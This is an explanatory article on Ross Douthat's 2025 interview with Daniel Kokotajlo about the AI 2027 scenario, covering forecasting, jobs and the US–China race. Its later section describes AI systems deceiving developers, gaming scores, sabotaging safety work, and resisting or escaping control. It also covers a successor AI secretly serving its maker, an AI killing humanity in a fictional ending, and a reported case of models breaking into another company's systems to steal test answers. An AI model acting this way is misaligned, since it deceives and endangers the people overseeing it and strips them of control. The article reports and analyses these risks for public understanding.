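# Ross Douthat's 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about the AI 2027 forecast

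## The forecaster, the forecast and the programme before May 2025

*An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) is an episode of *Interesting Times*, the New York Times interview podcast hosted by the columnist Ross Douthat. The newspaper released the episode, which runs just under an hour, on 15 May 2025. Douthat interviews Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They discuss AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had published online six weeks earlier. The scenario begins with unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 and reaches AI that surpasses humans at everything by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, that AI later kills humanity.

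The Times ran the transcript under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Many people were making alarming predictions about AI at the time, but Kokotajlo got more attention than most because he had worked at a leading AI company, had left it in protest, and had made an earlier forecast that anyone could check.

### Kokotajlo's record

Kokotajlo published an earlier forecast, the blog post *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research non-profit. It was an imagined history of AI over the next five years. He described 2022 as realistically as he could, then wrote each later year through 2026 as a continuation of the one before. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, and said that anyone who later held this against him should produce an equally detailed story that they had written in 2021.

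More than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo wrote a story in which companies turned text predictors into paid chatbots in 2022 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars to train the largest models in 2023. By 2025 in the story, developers were getting better answers by running models for longer instead of making them bigger. He also predicted a fight over chips between the United States and China in 2024, but the American export controls came in late 2022.

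Jonny Spicer scored the chapters for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), and marked 19 of 35 predictions wholly correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share that were wholly correct fell each year, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. The scores are rough, since Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Spicer had the impression that the technical claims did better than the claims about society, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated the technology.

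His wrong predictions fit that impression. Kokotajlo predicted that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, but they didn't. He also predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into rival territories by 2026, including a "Christian Coalition" network built by Mormons. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the editor Clara Collier (2026) took him through the post, and he conceded that both predictions were wrong. He also conceded that he had expected companies to train AI agents on games such as Diplomacy, when they instead used maths, coding and web research problems.

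Collier asked how far this record should move a sceptic of AI 2027. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", Kokotajlo answered. His reason, which seems right, is that AI 2027 covers fewer years than the 2021 post but more technological change. The post covered the steps from text prediction to chatbots to agents. AI 2027 adds large organisations of agents, AI that keeps learning on the job, new architectures and then a runaway acceleration of research, and a good record on the earlier steps is only weak evidence about these.

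OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022 as a governance researcher. The job limited what he could say in public, so a promised sequel about 2027 and beyond never appeared, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the launch post by the blogger Scott Alexander. Kokotajlo resigned in 2024. OpenAI's exit agreement at the time barred departing staff from ever criticising the company, and those who declined to sign could lose all their vested equity, according to Kelsey Piper, whom the software developer Simon Willison quoted. Kokotajlo declined to sign, with about $2 million at stake, according to TIME. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that the company had never used the provision and that he hadn't known of it, as Hannah Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*.

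Kokotajlo told Douthat he left because he thought OpenAI was not on track to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, or to put such AI under democratic control rather than under a possible dictatorship. His willingness to risk that much money is decent evidence that he means what he says, though it is no evidence that his dates are right.

### How the authors made AI 2027

After leaving, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, and AI 2027 was its first major release. The co-author Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, described the work to the podcaster Daniel Filan (2026) in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, the founder of an AI policy group, joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast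 chips and security part-time. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them engaging, which Lifland thinks probably contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

The authors used the same method as in 2021. They wrote the story up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They had feedback from over 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, or wargames. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise in which 8 to 14 people play out events from April 2027, when an American company has just automated coding and China has stolen a copy of its AI. The organisers start there because it is the last moment in their story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most of what Douthat and Kokotajlo later discussed happens after that point in the story.

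The forecasters based the date partly on trend extrapolation. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used the AI evaluator METR's measurement of the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80%, that length was 15 minutes in March 2025, and the forecasters estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic guessed that AI would need to handle tasks of about 250 working hours to automate the coding in AI research, which is about 1,000 times as long, or ten doublings.

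At a steady pace, ten doublings take 45 months, which leads to December 2028. Both forecasters thought it about as likely that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, in which case ten take 29 months, which leads to August 2027. The full model also adjusts for cost, for unreleased AI and for the help AI gives to its own developers. Lifland's guess at the task length needed was ten years, far longer than Jurkovic's, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. The forecast therefore depends on the task length needed and on whether progress speeds up, neither of which anybody could measure in 2025.

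Lifland told Filan that the timing forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning, and that they came late, when moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The story therefore did not come out of the model, although the compute estimates came earlier and went more or less straight into it.

### The storyline and its milestones

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 and 2026 its AI agents steadily improve, especially at coding, and begin to speed up the company's own research. In early 2027 they become good enough to automate programming, and China steals OpenBrain's leading model. By the third quarter of 2027 AI has taken over all of AI research, and human employees watch the results come in. Some employees find signs that the AIs are deceiving the company, and OpenBrain has to choose between an easy fix and a thorough one. If it chooses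 the easy fix, the story leads to the race ending, in which the AIs eventually kill humanity. The thorough fix leads to the slowdown ending, in which humans keep control.

The authors finished the race ending first. They added a second ending to show what success might look like and because, Lifland said, a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. Definitions vary, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a demanding one, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In his interview with Douthat, Kokotajlo used "superintelligence" to mean fully autonomous AI that is better than the best humans at everything.

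The scenario's first milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI good enough to automate the job of software engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic's more precise definition requires that a company be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

An intelligence explosion is the rapid acceleration that follows once AI does the work of improving AI. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) modelled it with a multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means one week of research with AI's help yields as much progress in AI software as five weeks without it.

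| Date in the race ending | Milestone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 5 |
| August 2027 | AI does the job of the best human AI researchers, faster and in many copies | 25 |
| November 2027 | AI is vastly better at AI research than any human | 250 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that human researchers alone, with a fixed supply of computing power, would need roughly 4, 19 and 95 years to cross the three gaps between these milestones. The multipliers reduce this total of more than a century to about one year. But even assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

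### Why 2027, if the authors expected it later

The year in the title, 2027, caused more confusion than anything else about the project. It was the authors' mode, the year they considered most likely, rather than their median, the date by which they gave the event a 50% chance of having happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. But the cumulative probability is only 30% by the end of 2027 and 45% by the end of 2028, and it passes 50% during 2029, so the median is 2029, two years after the mode. This forecaster thinks AGI probably won't arrive by the end of 2027.

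Forecasts of this kind tend towards later dates because many things can cause a delay. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post from the weeks after the launch, the team imagined a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest. None is likely enough to include in a story about the most likely course of events, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 66%.

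AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the forecasters' medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2050 in early 2020. It had fallen to about 2030 by that November, after the release of GPT-3. He told Douthat that this language model had convinced him AGI would probably come in his lifetime. His median reached 2027 in late 2022 and stayed there until January 2025. By the time AI 2027 came out, it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and three outside forecasters from FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033.

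The team said some of this at the time. In the Astral Codex Ten launch post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander explained that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Kokotajlo told Douthat near the start of the interview that his guess was now "more like 2028". Still, readers can easily take a title with a year in it for a prediction of that year, and the Times did so in its headline.

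### Douthat and his show

By the middle of May, AI Futures Project had counted almost a million visitors to the scenario's website in a few weeks, and 166,000 people had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo had also appeared on *Hard Fork*, the Times's technology podcast, and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Team members had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

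Douthat is a conservative and a Catholic who writes mainly about politics and religion, and *Interesting Times* was then a new show. He told Kokotajlo that reading AI 2027 had given him about two hours of "pretty dark thoughts", after which he turned to tariffs, the new pope and his children. He didn't claim to test the technical forecasts, and described his challenges as "pressure testing" in a limited way. He knew how slowly American politics and regulation move, and he was most sceptical of the forecast on those subjects. He opened the interview with jobs and closed it by asking what people would be for in the world the forecast describes, a question a technology reporter might have been less ready to ask.

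## What the interview said about jobs, robots and the race with China

Douthat opened with questions about jobs. Kokotajlo answered by describing the order in which he expects AI to take over work, and nearly everything else in the forecast depends on that order.

### Coding first, then AI research, then everything else

AI companies are building software agents, which Kokotajlo suggested thinking of as remote workers. Someone gives an agent a task, and it browses the web or writes, runs and corrects code, then returns with the work done ten minutes or half an hour later. By early 2027 in the scenario, these agents can do a software engineer's job. Coding is automated early because the companies are concentrating on it, although Kokotajlo told Douthat that call centre work might be automated sooner. He thought most other jobs would be safe at that stage, and agreed when Douthat added, "For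 18 months".

AI research involves a lot of programming, so in the forecast it speeds up once AI does the programming. AI then takes over the rest of the research, and progress speeds up again. After that, AI becomes better than people at AI research, and finally at everything. Kokotajlo thought it could take a year or less to get from AI much like that of 2025 to superintelligence.

Kokotajlo thinks the companies chose badly when they decided to automate their own jobs first. In July 2026 he told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that it would be far better for the world if they automated other people's jobs first and their own last. He worries about a large gap between what the companies have and what the public has seen. If AI researchers automate themselves first, most workplaces might look fairly normal until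 very late.

### Could one slow step hold everything up?

The scenario fits more than a century of human research into about a year. Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI objected to this in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. However large s gets, the speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − p).

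Newman pointed out that AI research includes many activities besides running experiments, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. In the comments on the post, he imagined 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, with AI little help on ten of them. Those ten are at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast, even if everything else takes no time. By the same arithmetic, the scenario's eventual 2,000-fold speedup would require that no more than 0.05% of the work go at human speed, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year.

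Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Newman had misread the milestones. The scenario's superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck, so no slow human step remains. As a comparison, Greenblatt said he would expect pure mathematics to go more than 1,000 times as fast if someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them all at 1,000 times human speed.

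Newman accepted this reply and, in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But the reply depends on milestones that are harder to reach. Greenblatt thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision. People would have to build the first such AI without its help. Newman said he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach, and he still found the largest speedups hard to believe.

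Greenblatt thought computing power was the more serious constraint, because experiments need chips and AI can't copy chips the way it copies itself. He guessed that better judgement about which experiments to run could make the same chips more than 100 times as useful. He reasoned that the median employee at an AI company is probably ten times worse at using computing power than the best one, so an AI that surpassed the best employee by twice that gap would be 100 times better. He called this a naive extrapolation, and it goes well beyond anything anyone has measured.

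By 2026 researchers could at least test whether AI can do the parts of research that aren't engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The people who wrote the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clearly rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

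The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They spent less than half of their model usage budget. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance, but mostly responded by adding caveats.

The test covered two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were grading. Newman, Kapoor and Kapoor's collaborator Arvind Narayanan, who had all argued against fast timelines before, helped write the study. The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it repeated one task, but stronger models have come out since. The result also fits the order Kokotajlo described, in which engineering comes first.

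In 2026, Newman reported a figure less favorable to the forecast on his blog, Second Thoughts. The AI 2027 team estimated that the boost AI was giving to AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point.

### Richer, with fewer jobs

Douthat asked how a society gets richer while its people lose their jobs. Kokotajlo answered that an employer replaces a worker with AI because AI does the job better, faster and more cheaply, so the employer gains even though the worker loses. When this happens across the whole economy, costs and prices fall, and total output booms. Douthat's examples were an electric car that costs far less to design and build, and houses cheap enough to end the housing crisis.

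So far this is the usual account of automation. In that account, though, the savings also pay for new kinds of work, and the people who lost their jobs move into it. Kokotajlo thinks AGI breaks this step, because whatever new job people might move to, AGI could do that one too. (A transcript in circulation prints this answer without a speaker's name, as if Douthat were still talking. It is Kokotajlo's. The speaker contrasts past automation with "how I expect it to work in the future", and Douthat's name introduces the very next paragraph.)

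Economists have a standard reply, which Tyler Cowen gave in a talk on life after AGI. He expected more leisure rather than mass unemployment, because many jobs still require humans and because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, since an hour of typing takes an hour away from surgery. Similarly, if computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other work to people, even work that AI could do better.

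This is a good answer to the claim that no jobs would be left, but it leaves open how much the remaining jobs would pay. If running another AI worker costs two dollars an hour, employers won't pay a person much more than that for the same work. So wages would depend a lot on how cheap AI gets and how many jobs need a human.

Douthat said the stock market and tax revenue would boom, people would steadily lose their jobs, and there would be an immediate debate about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Asked what people would do all day, Kokotajlo said he imagined they would protest, and companies and governments would then buy them off with handouts.

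Neither man discussed how the money would get from the companies to the public. A government that relies on taxing wages would have to tax profits or computing power instead, just as the companies that own the AI were becoming very powerful. Kokotajlo's team has since written more about this in *AI 2040: Plan A*, its 2026 scenario of what ought to happen. In that scenario only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and the public lives well on a "citizens' dividend". But it assumes a lot of deliberate policy, including an agreement with China to slow AI down, whereas the handouts described in the interview follow a race with China.

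### The dispute over robot plumbers

Software alone can't replace a plumber, and Douthat had just watched a video of advanced robots struggling to open a refrigerator door. In Kokotajlo's forecast, superintelligences do the robot engineering, and they learn more from each real-world trial than people would. He said that most people instead picture human engineers gradually improving robots, as they do now.

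Douthat granted that AI could design the robots, but he doubted that anyone could build them so quickly. A robot factory needs land and suppliers, which people control, and he knew from writing about zoning how long it can take to secure them. He bet that five to ten years would pass between the AI working out how best to build a robot plumber and "tons and tons of factories" making them. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but guessed that it would go substantially faster.

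Kokotajlo thought car factories might be converted into robot factories in less than a year, perhaps six months. He expected governments to set up special economic zones with no red tape and to help the AI companies find money, raw materials and human labour. He also pointed to the Second World War, when the United States turned car factories into bomber factories within a couple of years, and argued that superintelligence would manage such a conversion better than the best humans.

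The wartime example is good evidence that a government can push zoning and permits aside when it wants something badly enough, but much weaker evidence for a six-month timeline. Better planning would have saved some of the time, but people still had to make the tools, move the materials and learn the work, and it isn't clear how much intelligence speeds those up. The team later accepted part of Douthat's point. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) acknowledged that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially in building robots and refitting factories, though the team didn't think these were insurmountable.

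The two men may also have disagreed less than it seemed. Later in the interview, Kokotajlo said that superintelligences and their robots would probably produce effectively all wealth "in 10 years", or about 2035. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, the robot factories would arrive between 2033 and 2038 under Douthat's bet.

Douthat also expected delay because people might not want the robots. A robot plumber might never be much better than a human one, in which case many customers would keep the human "for all kinds of very human reasons". He conceded that the best AI models might already be better than a human research assistant in some respects, but said he would keep hiring a human anyway. He thought such stubbornness could slow things down a lot unless AI was "immediately 200 percent better".

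Kokotajlo replied that the speed was hard to predict but didn't matter much politically. He argued that even if the robot economy took five years to build instead of one, the extra time might not help. If the AIs deceived the White House and the companies throughout, and everyone thought things were going well, nobody would use that time to change course.

That reply is fair about the danger from AI, but it doesn't answer Douthat's point about jobs. Four more years of work matter a great deal to a plumber. The reply also depends on nobody noticing the deception. The first principle of *Plan A* is to buy time, so Kokotajlo plainly thinks time is valuable to people who know they need it.

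### Why China matters to the argument

Kokotajlo's main explanation for why a government would create these zones despite protests from plumbers is rivalry with China. He asked Douthat to imagine a president whose superintelligences present detailed, well-supported forecasts. They tell the president that they could transform the economy in one year if the rules are waived or in ten if the rules stay, and that China might not wait. Kokotajlo thought the president would be very sympathetic to this argument.

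Kokotajlo then described what each side would fear. If both countries had superintelligence, but one kept it shut away while the other let it redesign its factories and armed forces, he thought the second country would be completely dominant after a year or so. It would sell better and cheaper products than anyone else, and its fleets of stealth drones could defeat the other side's air force and army. It might even undermine nuclear deterrence by preventing the other side from striking back after an attack, perhaps using lasers to shoot down its missiles.

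Kokotajlo admitted that he couldn't say what the weapon would be. But he thought that anyone who assumed superintelligences would fail to find one, given a year, plenty of money and no red tape, was refusing to face the risk. Douthat compared the situation to the darkest days of the Cold War, when each side feared a first strike. Even a rumour of such a weapon is dangerous, because a country that expects to lose its deterrent next year has a reason to act this year.

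The argument depends only on leaders believing that the other side might get something like the lasers, which is much easier to accept than the lasers actually working. A closer race would presumably make the fear worse, and some early critics expected one. For example, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the scenario underestimated China's chance of matching or overtaking the United States, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues.

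Fear could also push both governments towards a deal. Kokotajlo stressed that AI 2027 was a forecast, not a recommendation, and that a race like this would be bad for humanity. His team's *Plan A* proposes a US–China agreement, with inspections, to prevent such a race. The team gives that plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance.

### The case that AI will spread slowly

Less than two weeks after AI 2027 came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a much more general version of Douthat's objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity did, but over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations have to adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Faster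 AI research speeds up invention, but they argue that most of the benefits and risks come from the later stages.

History gives them some support. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power's gains came only after 1830, according to a 2025 article in the IMF's magazine. Steam required workers to move into factories, and electricity required new production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan points out that their use amounted to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed.

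The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy an AI tool that predicts sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. The team also noted that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently AI learned from data, which could change.

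These numbers show that people pick up AI quickly, but not that it replaces anyone, since a doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT is still the doctor. The team's better argument is that its forecast depends mainly on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't delay an intelligence explosion, though it might delay the job losses.

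The writer Anton Leicht questioned whether AI companies can get that far ahead of everyone else. He argued that progress needs ever larger investments, and that investors will want to see AI succeed in the wider economy before they fund the next round. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for a year, which is how long the intelligence explosion takes in their forecast. Their answer would look much weaker if the explosion took five years.

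*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) sets out where the two groups agree, but they still disagreed about what happens when AI automates AI research. Kokotajlo's side expects progress to accelerate rapidly around then, while the other side expects gradual, year-on-year improvement.

A year later Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the slow-adoption view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously enough to plan regular tests of it. But they still think the pace of change in society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, which has improved rapidly, and its performance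 on open-ended tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues now put more weight on removing the obstacles. If someone says that AI will soon cure most diseases, they may be told that clinical trials take years, and the conversation usually stops there. Kapoor and colleagues want to then ask how to make trials faster. This brings them a little closer to Kokotajlo, who also thinks governments can remove obstacles. But he expects governments to do it in a hurry, on the advice of superintelligences, while Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform themselves deliberately.

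### AI in programming by 2026

Kokotajlo expected automation to start with programming, and programmers took up AI early. In a Stack Overflow survey that the AI Futures Project cited in 2025, 62% of programmers said they already used AI to help them code. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, estimated that AI wrote 30% of the company's code.

A year later, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering for a research project on their own. The researchers didn't compare the agents with a company's best engineers, whom the scenario's superhuman coder has to outperform.

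Faster coding also doesn't speed up the rest of a software project, so Newman's original objection applies here. If coding were 40% of the work of releasing software, even instant coding would make the whole job only about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's reply doesn't answer the objection here, because the AI that Kirgis and colleagues tested was not yet better than people at every step.

None of these figures measures employment. A firm whose programmers write code faster might need fewer of them, or it might give them more to do. Economy-wide unemployment in 2026 cannot settle the argument either, because Kokotajlo expected most jobs to survive until after AI had automated coding.

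## What the interview said about deception, the two endings and political power

Kokotajlo said that job losses and an arms race would be quite bad for humanity, and Douthat pointed out that they hadn't yet reached the really bad part, which is misalignment. An AI is misaligned when the goals it pursues differ from the goals its developers meant to give it. Kokotajlo thinks that developers can't easily tell an AI that follows its rules from one that only pretends to, and that this was already true in 2025.

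### How training could produce the wrong goals

A programmer could write a goal into a line of ordinary software, but Kokotajlo told Douthat that a modern AI, which is a huge neural network, probably has no "goal slot". Developers give it tasks, score the results, and adjust the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Whatever goals it has result from that process.

Kokotajlo compared this to a call centre worker who seems to want to solve the caller's problem. If the worker's pay depends on something else, they may care more about avoiding blame than about helping, while sounding just as friendly to the caller.

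In AI 2027, the company mostly scores its AIs on how impressive their research is. It adds some honesty training, but it can't look inside an AI to check whether it believes what it says, so it can only penalise the lies it catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest report of a failed experiment scores 6, and a false report of success scores 10 if the graders believe it and −10 if they don't. A lie caught with probability q scores 10 − 20q on average, which is more than the honest report scores whenever q is below 20%. Training on these scores would get rid of the clumsy lies and reinforce the ones that graders usually miss.

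Kokotajlo thinks the AIs would end up caring about success, science, cooperation with copies of themselves and appearing to be good. The company wanted them to follow its rules, which included always being honest, and to follow instructions within those rules.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe this happening in stages. The company first successfully trains a model to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Long training on difficult tasks then weakens these traits. The model starts to treat convenient falsehoods as not really dishonest. It also learns to gather resources and flatter people, at first as a way of helping and eventually as ends in themselves. By September 2027 the company's best model, Agent-4, treats the rules much as a chief executive might treat regulations, as an annoyance to comply with only where necessary.

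By 2025 there was good evidence that training can reward cheating. OpenAI had caught models hacking the grading system in one of its training runs, partly because the models wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. It is much less clear that such training produces lasting goals that an AI would protect from its developers. AI 2027 acknowledges that researchers have no consensus about this and presents Agent-4's goals as a best guess.

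### Lies, mistakes and tests

Douthat asked whether hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up, are a kind of deception. Kokotajlo said it was the other way round. He thinks most hallucinations are mistakes, and he uses "lie" only when there is evidence that the AI knew the statement was false. An AI that misremembers a reference, for example, has made a mistake, but AI 2027 cites research in which models in some cases knew that their citations were fake. Human raters had given higher scores to answers with citations, so the models learned to supply them.

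Douthat had read that newer models were better at maths but hallucinated more, and he hoped such trade-offs might limit how far AI could go. Kokotajlo agreed that progress wouldn't be smooth. He was pleased that AIs were already lying and gaming their scores, because it gave the companies a couple of years to look for a fix. He wanted to know whether they would solve the underlying problem or just cover it up.

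He also said that AIs behave differently when they think they are being tested. The system cards that developers publish with new models partly support this. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. But a model can recognise a test without behaving any worse outside it. To show that a model does behave worse, researchers have to observe it misbehaving when it thinks it is unobserved.

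In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The break-in fits the call centre example well, since the models pursued the score instead of doing the task. It is weaker evidence for the patient, long-term scheming that the AI 2027 forecast also depends on.

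### The two endings

Both endings start from the same discovery. By September 2027 OpenBrain has about 300,000 copies of Agent-4 doing its research. The safety team finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety work, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Probes that read the network's internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. The evidence is inconclusive because the probes give false alarms. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the government forms a joint committee with the company. OpenBrain's Chinese rival is two months behind.

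The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, so two members changing their votes would switch the ending.

In the race ending, OpenBrain takes the easy fix of adjusting the rules and retraining Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 wins officials' trust with excellent advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would be plausible even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

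In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own side to build robot factories and weapons. A year later the two countries make peace and replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, which secretly serves the goals of the AIs that designed it. By then people have cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income, and they trust the AI more with each week that passes without trouble. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion. Douthat compared this to exterminating a colony of bunnies that made it slightly harder to grow carrots, and Kokotajlo agreed.

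In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It brings in outside experts, who question isolated copies about their research and get contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. It is also misaligned, but the researchers can read its plans. They try one training method after another, checking its thoughts each time, until they have a model with the right goals. That model then helps them build more capable ones.

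Douthat described this ending as a world where the AIs in both countries stay loyal to the people running them, but in AI 2027 only the American AI does. The Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its own country in return for a share of the resources in space, and in 2030 it helps overthrow the government in Beijing.

The slowdown is also very short: superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. In the July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said that getting a mind smarter than its makers to share their values would obviously take more than three months, and probably more than a year.

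Wei Dai, a commenter on the scenario, raised a different problem with the slowdown ending. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it could read the messages about its own detection. Dai asked why it would let the company lock its memory without fighting back.

Kokotajlo called this a good objection, and he and his colleagues printed his answer. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at office politics. The committee might decide out of Agent-4's sight and act before it could react. Trying to escape earlier would have been very risky. And if Agent-4 could talk its way out, the result would look like the race ending, so the objection mainly makes the slowdown ending less plausible.

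That last point is a large concession, because it makes the hopeful ending depend on the AI failing to defend itself. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revisits the question in a new scenario with three closely matched American companies. It departs from the original when OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and a reader of the LessWrong version named Agent-4's resistance as one of the new scenario's two assumptions.

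### Who controls AIs that obey

Even if AIs do what people tell them, there is still the problem of who gives the orders. Kokotajlo explained this problem to Douthat using the "intelligence curse", a version of the resource curse that affects some oil-rich countries. At present even dictators depend on their people for wealth and soldiers. If a dictator is too repressive, people leave, the economy shrinks, and the country loses power relative to freer ones. Once AIs and robots provide the wealth and the army, a ruler no longer has this reason to treat people well.

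Douthat expected an oligarchy, in which a "priestly cast" of AI experts shared power with a few people in Washington. Kokotajlo thought it would be a bit worse, because expertise wouldn't matter much. Power would belong to whoever controlled the "armies" of superintelligences, and he expected only one to three such armies to exist. By default, each would answer to a company's chief executive. He thought the White House would probably step in before then and take some control, but that would still leave very few people in charge.

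He didn't think this was inevitable. In many countries whoever commands the army rules, but the United States limits what anyone can do with its army. He suggested that a democratic body could similarly decide what goals the AIs have, and that ordinary people, or at least Congress, could see what they were doing.

The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out that human soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, and a would-be dictator has to worry that they will. An AI might be more loyal than any soldier. In an appendix to the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that developers could train military AIs to refuse to help with coups and to stay out of constitutional crises. But someone would have to insist on that training, and the people best placed to do so are the ones whose power it would limit.

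In the slowdown ending, the AIs answer to a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president. The committee lets the 2028 election go ahead mostly fairly, but AI 2027 considers it plausible either that the committee later gives up its power or that it keeps it for good.

### What AI leaders want

Douthat asked whether the people leading AI development hoped for a good outcome for everyone or imagined themselves as world dictators. Kokotajlo said it was hard to tell, because nobody should take their words at face value. He added that these leaders had discussed both dictatorship and loss of control for years.

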